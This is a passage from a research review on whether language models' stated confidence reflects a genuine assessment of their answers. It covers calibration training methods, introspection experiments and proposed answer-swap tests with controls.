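The ablation does not include AUROC, but its Brier scores can be compared with that of a model that always states its average accuracy A. Such a model would score A(1 − A), which is about 0.20 for Gemma on both datasets. With only the language and divergence terms, Gemma scored 0.167 on TriviaQA, so its confidence did carry information about correctness. On MMLU it scored 0.205, no better than constant confidence would. With all four terms, it scored 0.186 on MMLU, a modest improvement.

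The margin term complicates the causal claim. It is meant to make confidence depend on the answer in the right direction, but without the divergence term it did little to improve Gemma's calibration on MMLU and made Llama's slightly worse. Training with it may have failed to create that dependence, or may have created it without improving calibration. Running the swap test on every version in the table would show whether ECE falls as answer dependence rises.

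### Separate targets before and after the answer

CALIBER, the method of Finlay and colleagues, trains a model to state its confidence as a number twice, once before it starts reasoning and again after its answer. During training, the model attempts each problem 32 times. If 24 attempts succeed, the target for the first number is 0.75 in every attempt. The target for the second is 1 in the 24 successful attempts and 0 in the other eight.

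The training uses reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded responses more likely. With c for the correctness of an attempt and s for the share of successful attempts, the reward is

reward = c + format + [1 − (pre − s)²] + [1 − (post − c)²]

where "format" is 1 if the response has the required structure and 0 otherwise. Training everything at once made the pre-answer numbers collapse to a few values, because s is the same for all attempts at a problem and the other rewards varied much more. Finlay and colleagues therefore began with a period of training on the pre-answer confidence alone.

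They applied the method to models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, using mathematics problems. For comparison, they used one of the two targets to train models that stated only a post-answer confidence. All scores below are for post-answer confidence.

| Model | Training target | Mathematics ECE | Mathematics AUROC | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | This answer's correctness | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.161 | 0.814 |
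| 7B | Success rate on the question | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.121 | 0.840 |
| 7B | CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.082 | 0.809 |
| 30B | This answer's correctness | 0.029 | 0.807 | 0.144 | 0.808 |
| 30B | Success rate on the question | 0.039 | 0.787 | 0.183 | 0.868 |
| 30B | CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.797 | 0.111 | 0.857 |

CALIBER had the lowest ECE throughout. The mathematics figures are probably somewhat optimistic for every method, because the researchers used the same problems to choose which version of each model to report. Accuracy on these problems was 0.9 and 1.6 percentage points lower after training with CALIBER than after training on correctness alone.

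On TriviaQA, models trained towards the success rate on the question had the highest AUROC at both sizes. That target is the same for right and wrong answers to a question, so it doesn't train the model to distinguish between them. A high AUROC after training is therefore poor evidence that stated confidence depends on the answer, including for ADVICE and ConfTuner.

Finlay and colleagues also swapped CALIBER's two targets. The swap raised ECE for both model sizes on all three datasets outside mathematics. On SimpleQA, for example, the smaller model's ECE rose from 0.296 to 0.529. On mathematics, the larger model's ECE rose from 0.022 to 0.087, but the smaller model's fell slightly. Matching each number to its own target seems to matter most on unfamiliar questions.

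The change between the two numbers is better evidence of whether confidence depends on the answer. On mathematics problems, the 30-billion-parameter model's average confidence fell from 0.936 to 0.868 when its answer was right, and from 0.912 to 0.646 when it was wrong. The smaller model's rose from 0.785 to 0.835 for right answers and fell from 0.626 to 0.545 for wrong ones. In one example, the smaller model set up a wrong equation for a problem about the spread of flu, found that it had no whole-number solution, and answered 14 anyway. Its confidence dropped from 0.80 to 0.30.

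These shifts suggest that the models used their reasoning or their answers. But the right and wrong answers come largely from different questions, and a model can also tell that a question is hard when its attempt goes badly. The researchers sampled at least three responses per question, so they could check whether confidence still differs between right and wrong answers to the same question.

CALIBER's pre-answer confidence worked less well in the larger model. Its average for right answers and its average for wrong answers both stayed between 0.876 and 0.936 on four datasets, although accuracy ranged from about 5% on SimpleQA to 82% on mathematics.

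### Learning how consistently a model answers

A model trained to predict its accuracy may have learned to predict something correlated with it instead. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, studied this in ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The training target was the probability that the original model gave to the correct option.

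Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated at only 0.04 with this probability. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics held out from training. But the first figure uses a number the model wrote, while the second uses the output of a probe trained together with the model. The retrained copies could no longer answer questions, so the result concerns a learned predictor of accuracy, not improved stated confidence in a working chatbot.

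Yax and colleagues compared this predictor with output consistency, which measures how concentrated a model's probabilities are on one option. For M options with probabilities pⱼ,

consistency = 1 − H/log M, where H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

It is 1 if the model always gives the same answer and 0 if every option is equally likely. For a four-option question about Australia's capital, it could take the following values:

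| Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Probability of the correct answer | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The first two models are equally consistent, but one almost always answers correctly and the other almost always answers "Sydney". A predictor based on consistency would give both the same high confidence.

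On medical questions, after training on other medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). The predictions were far too high for many questions on which the model reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, they correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The held-out arithmetic questions were easy multiplications, which closely resemble the additions and harder multiplications in the training set.

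Similarity to the training questions seems to explain the difference. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medical questions, the models' predictions followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across more than 38,000 test questions, predictions moved closer to consistency and further from accuracy as questions became less similar to the training data.

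The two signals also appeared at different times. The correlation with consistency peaked early in training. On science and medicine, the models later learned to predict their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but on the held-out topics their predictions still followed consistency. Yax and colleagues compare the later signal to what an outside observer could learn by watching which questions a model gets right. Consistency is available for any question, but it cannot distinguish a false belief from a true one that the model holds just as firmly.

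A probe at the end of the network might detect consistency only because the network has almost finished computing the answer probabilities there, so the researchers repeated the training with a probe in the middle. The correlation with accuracy was lower, at 0.55, but predictions on science and medicine still followed consistency. On arithmetic, the advantage for accuracy almost disappeared.

Output consistency is the same whichever option the model chooses, so confidence based on it does not depend on the answer. A model trained with ADVICE could instead base its confidence on the probability of the particular answer it is rating. Its confidence would then depend on the answer, but in the second row of the table it would still be 97% confident in "Sydney".

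## What would show that a report is grounded

Training can improve both calibration and discrimination without making a model assess its answers, so neither score can show that a confidence report is grounded. Researchers have proposed several signs that a report came from assessing the answer or its reasoning. Most of these proposals come from a wider debate about introspection in language models, meaning their ability to report on their own internal states.

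### Changing with the answer and with little else

The clearest sign is that confidence rises and falls with the quality of the answer while the question stays the same. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires more generally that a model's description of an internal state be accurate and that it change if the state changes. Accuracy alone is not enough, since a model may correctly call itself a transformer, the usual type of network for language models, only because training taught it the phrase. Xia and colleagues' sensitivity score applies a similar idea to confidence.

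The objection is that right and wrong answers can also differ in how familiar their wording is. In Kim and Kang's models, familiarity affected confidence more than truth did.

A grounded report should also stay the same when things irrelevant to what it describes change. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini models to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether their sampling temperature was high or low. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Some of the judgements were right. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues repeated the test on four newer models and varied the request. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual"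 sentence, whatever the real setting.

Stability is not enough either, because a model that always states 90% confidence is perfectly stable.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) propose testing self-assessment on unfamiliar topics. A model might learn during training which kinds of question it usually gets wrong, but those patterns are unlikely to hold for very different questions. If its self-assessment stays accurate on these, it is probably based on something else, though not necessarily on an assessment of the answer. In Yax and colleagues' experiments, the signal that carried over to new topics was the consistency of a model's answers, which is as high for firmly held false beliefs as for true ones.

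### An assessment inside the model

Behaviour alone doesn't show what happens between the answer and the report. Lindsey requires the model to have an internal representation of the state it describes, formed before or while it reports that state. If an experimenter stimulates the neurons for "love" and the model says that it is thinking about love, the stimulation may have produced the word directly, without any such representation.

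Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make a similar demand and explain why accuracy cannot satisfy it. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its output might be reliable and would be caused by the activations, but the rule would not involve monitoring the model's state as such. To distinguish such a rule from monitoring, they suggest cases where the activations are large without interference, and cases where interference leaves their size unchanged.

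Experiments on injected concepts show how hard it is to draw this distinction. Lindsey added a concept's activation pattern to Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Singh and colleagues tried a similar test on open models and added trials in which the prompt, instead of an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. With one wording of the instructions, Llama 3.1 70B correctly reported an injection in 40.2% of injection trials but attributed the effect to the prompt in 37.6%, so it may have detected only that something was unusual.

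*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports a compatible result with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model detected up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, but correctly named at most 13.9% of the concepts. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". With one injection setting, it also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

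A general alarm of this kind could affect an answer swap. Lindsey forced Claude to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to. Claude usually called the word an accident. Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the word as intended more often when he injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations before the forced reply, but not when he injected it afterward. Some models can therefore compare a reply with what they were about to say. In an answer swap, this comparison could lower confidence in any inserted answer, including a correct one.

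Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, look for a shared cause of a model's report and the behaviour it describes. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to make choices for 100 invented characters with random hidden preferences. Early in training, the model's choices followed those preferences closely (correlation 0.82), but its descriptions of the preferences matched its choices only weakly (0.25). Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model was never trained to describe the preferences.

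They then built 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and measured how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The contributions to choosing and to reporting had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones.

This test needs adapting for confidence, because a signal shared by the answer and the confidence in it would fit a first-order account. A better test would compare stating confidence with another task that requires assessing the answer, such as deciding whether to replace it.

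Singh and colleagues would also count it as evidence if a model used its assessment for other purposes. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested this without asking for confidence. In his Delegate Game, a model tries to maximize its team's score by either answering each question or passing it to a teammate. Ackerman measured how well these decisions correlated with whether the model had previously answered the same questions correctly, after adjusting for cues such as topic and length. The partial correlation never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four question sets.

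Cues to a question's difficulty often predicted the decisions at least as well. For nearly 30% of the cues that predicted delegation, models delegated more of the questions they were better at. The game also has only one answer per question, so a model's internal estimate of the question's difficulty could explain the correlation.

In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, the prompt tells a model that its earlier answer, which it can no longer see, was wrong, and asks for another. In the neutral baseline, it says the answer was lost in transmission. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed their answers more often when told they were wrong than in the baseline, and none of the simpler strategies Ackerman considered explained this. These models seem able to anticipate their own answers. A model with this ability could favour an answer because it matches the one it expected to give, without judging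 whether it is right.

### Knowledge that an outsider lacks

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains privileged access with the example of hunger, since people usually know they are hungry without watching what they do. Binder and colleagues looked for something similar in language models by training models to predict features of their own replies, such as the second character, and training other models on the same information about those replies. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o.

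After further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour (35.4%) better than the old (21.7%). Binder and colleagues suggest that a model internally simulates its reply and then reports the feature it was asked about. Models did not have an advantage in predicting themselves on every task. Llama scored 74.5% at predicting whether it would give in to hints and follow-up questions, and GPT-4o scored 76.5% at predicting the same about Llama.

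Other tests have found no advantage. Song and colleagues found that models were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes the evidence as mixed.

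Even a clear advantage over outsiders would not show that confidence depends on the answer. Ashuach and colleagues found such an advantage in activations recorded before the model answered, so a report based on those activations could give "Canberra" and "Sydney" the same confidence.

### Checking an answer as a stranger would

A model that checks its own answer, "Canberra", against what it learned about Australia in training could check a user's answer the same way. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of check counts as self-knowledge.

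Comșa and Shanahan give the most permissive definition. They call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report, even if that process runs through the model's visible text. A model could also judge its uncertainty by sampling several answers and comparing them.

Song and colleagues object with the example of an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature. On waking, the person reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the report, but anyone could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require the report to come from a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Lindsey finds this definition more compelling and likewise excludes descriptions that a model could infer from its own earlier output. Moran and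 Whiting also exclude models that solve a problem before judging whether they can.

Singh and colleagues note that some philosophers consider a similar procedure an ordinary way to gain self-knowledge. On this "transparent" account, people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. Singh and colleagues criticize a stronger claim, that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their hidden states.

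The disagreement arises partly because the reports are about different things. Temperature is a fact about the model, whereas the correctness of "Canberra" is a fact about Australia. Confidence in an answer has to take account of that answer, so banning the use of visible output would exclude most useful reports. An outside check is enough for a user deciding whether to accept "Canberra", but it would not support a claim about why the model gave that answer. If another model can check the answer better, the user would do better to ask that model.

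### The feeling of knowing in people

Psychologists face a related problem with the feeling of knowing, the sense of knowing an answer before being able to produce it. Reder and Ritter (1992) showed that familiarity with a question's terms can create this feeling even when a person doesn't know the answer. Koriat (1993) proposed instead that the feeling depends on how much information comes to mind during the search for the answer, whether or not that information is correct.

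In Reder and Ritter's account, the feeling resembles a signal that depends only on the question. In Koriat's account, it depends on the attempt to answer but involves no check of the result. Singh and colleagues cite Koriat's later work on such shallow cues as a reason for caution about apparent self-knowledge in language models.

### Four reporters and five tests

An invented example shows how experiments could distinguish between sources of confidence. A model has to work out when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:40 and travels for 95 minutes. In its reasoning trace, the model writes that 95 minutes is 1 hour and 35 minutes, that one hour after departure is 15:40, and that 35 minutes remain. It then correctly answers 16:15. Because the trace stops before the result, an experimenter can change or hide the answer without editing the trace.

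Suppose the model gets 70% of such questions right. Its confidence could come from any of four simple reporters:

- **The question reader** always states 70% for questions of this kind.
- **The self-truster** states 90% for any answer in the model's own turn and 60% for any answer in the user's.
- **The answer checker** works from the question and states 95% for a right answer and 5% for a wrong one. If it cannot see the answer, it states 70%.
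- **The tone reader** states 90% after a calm trace and 50% after a hesitant one.

The answer swap replaces 16:15 with 16:05. The speaker change moves the trace and the answer into the user's message. Masking replaces the answer with a note that the experimenter has hidden it.

The trace error comes in two versions, both of which keep 16:15 as the answer. The silent version changes 35 minutes to 25 throughout the trace. The corrected version gives 25 minutes, then a hesitation, then 35. The activation swap copies the activations just after the answer from the run with 16:05 into the run with 16:15.

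| Reporter | Original | Answer swap | Speaker change | Masking | Silent trace error | Corrected trace error | Activation swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question reader | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Self-truster | 90% | 90% | 60% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Answer checker | 95% | 5% | 95% | 70% | 95% | 95% | falls towards 5% |
| Tone reader | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 90% |

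The relevant measure is the change in confidence from the original, since real models could start from any level. The answer swap changes only the answer checker's confidence, so it cannot distinguish between the question reader, the self-truster and the tone reader. Masking and the activation swap cannot distinguish between these three either.

The speaker change identifies the self-truster but cannot separate the answer checker, which examines the answer, from the question reader, which ignores it. The corrected trace error identifies only the tone reader. Together with the answer swap, these two tests separate all six pairs of reporters.

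The silent trace error does not change any of these reporters' confidence. It is meant to detect a model that checks the answer against the trace instead of the question. The altered trace leads to 16:05, so such a model would report less confidence in 16:15. Its report would be grounded in the reasoning, even though the reasoning is now wrong.

The activation swap also helps locate where in the network the answer influences the stated confidence. Both runs must use the same question, or the copied activations could carry information about a different question's difficulty.

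None of the tests changes the question reader's confidence, so the experimenter can identify it only by elimination. A model that writes 70% after every question would give the same results. Asking about a much harder journey would distinguish the two models, because only the question reader would lower its confidence.

Real models may combine several of these sources. Suppose a model starts at 40% and adds 20 points for a right answer, 15 for an answer in its own turn and 15 for a calm trace. Swapping a right answer for a wrong one lowers its confidence by 20 points, so its confidence does depend on the answer. But the model would give 70% to a wrong answer in its own turn after a calm trace, and only 60% to a right answer in the user's turn after a hesitant one. An experimenter can measure all three effects by testing every combination of two answers, two speakers and two tones, which takes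 eight prompts per question.

### Controls

A model that simply favours its usual answers can look like one that checks the answer. If it usually answers 16:15, its confidence will fall when the experimenter inserts 16:05. The experimenter should therefore use right and wrong answers that are equally plausible, similar in length and format, and about equally likely to come from the model.

A further control is to use questions that the model usually gets wrong but answers correctly when a separate prompt offers both the right and wrong answers. On these questions, a model that checks the answer it is given should be more confident in the right one, while a model that follows its habits should be more confident in the wrong one. Other questions that the model usually gets wrong are less useful, because a model with a false belief would prefer the wrong answer even if it checked carefully.

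Inserted answers may also lower confidence because they are unexpected. To test this, the experimenter can insert a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as "a quarter past four in the afternoon". If confidence falls as much as it does for 16:05, the model may be reacting to the surprise. A similar control for the activation swap is to ask for the model's confidence in an unrelated fact after the swap. If that confidence also falls, the swap has probably made the model less confident in general.

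The confidence scale must leave room for the score to change. The experimenter should therefore record the probability of each score, choose questions that produce a wide range of confidence, and include an absurd answer such as "Tuesday" to confirm that the score can fall.

Comparing models of different accuracy raises another problem, because confidence can look more informative when the task itself is easier. Liu and colleagues describe a correction from psychology called the M-ratio:

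M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

d′ measures performance on the task, and meta-d′ measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The swap tests are still needed alongside the ratio meta-d′/d′, because confidence that depends only on the question's difficulty can also raise meta-d′.

Replacements should look as natural as possible. Edited traces should keep their original length, activations should come from real runs, and the activation swap needs a nearby control position.

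A test for privileged access also needs a second model that judges the same text. The experimenter should choose the prompts and the position for the activation swap using one set of topics, then repeat the tests on other topics without adjusting anything.

Researchers also need to decide in advance how large an effect counts as success. One reasonable standard would be that stated confidence averages at least 20 percentage points higher for right answers than for equally plausible wrong ones in each of the four combinations of speaker and tone. An average over all four could hide a combination in which the model's confidence doesn't depend on its answer at all.
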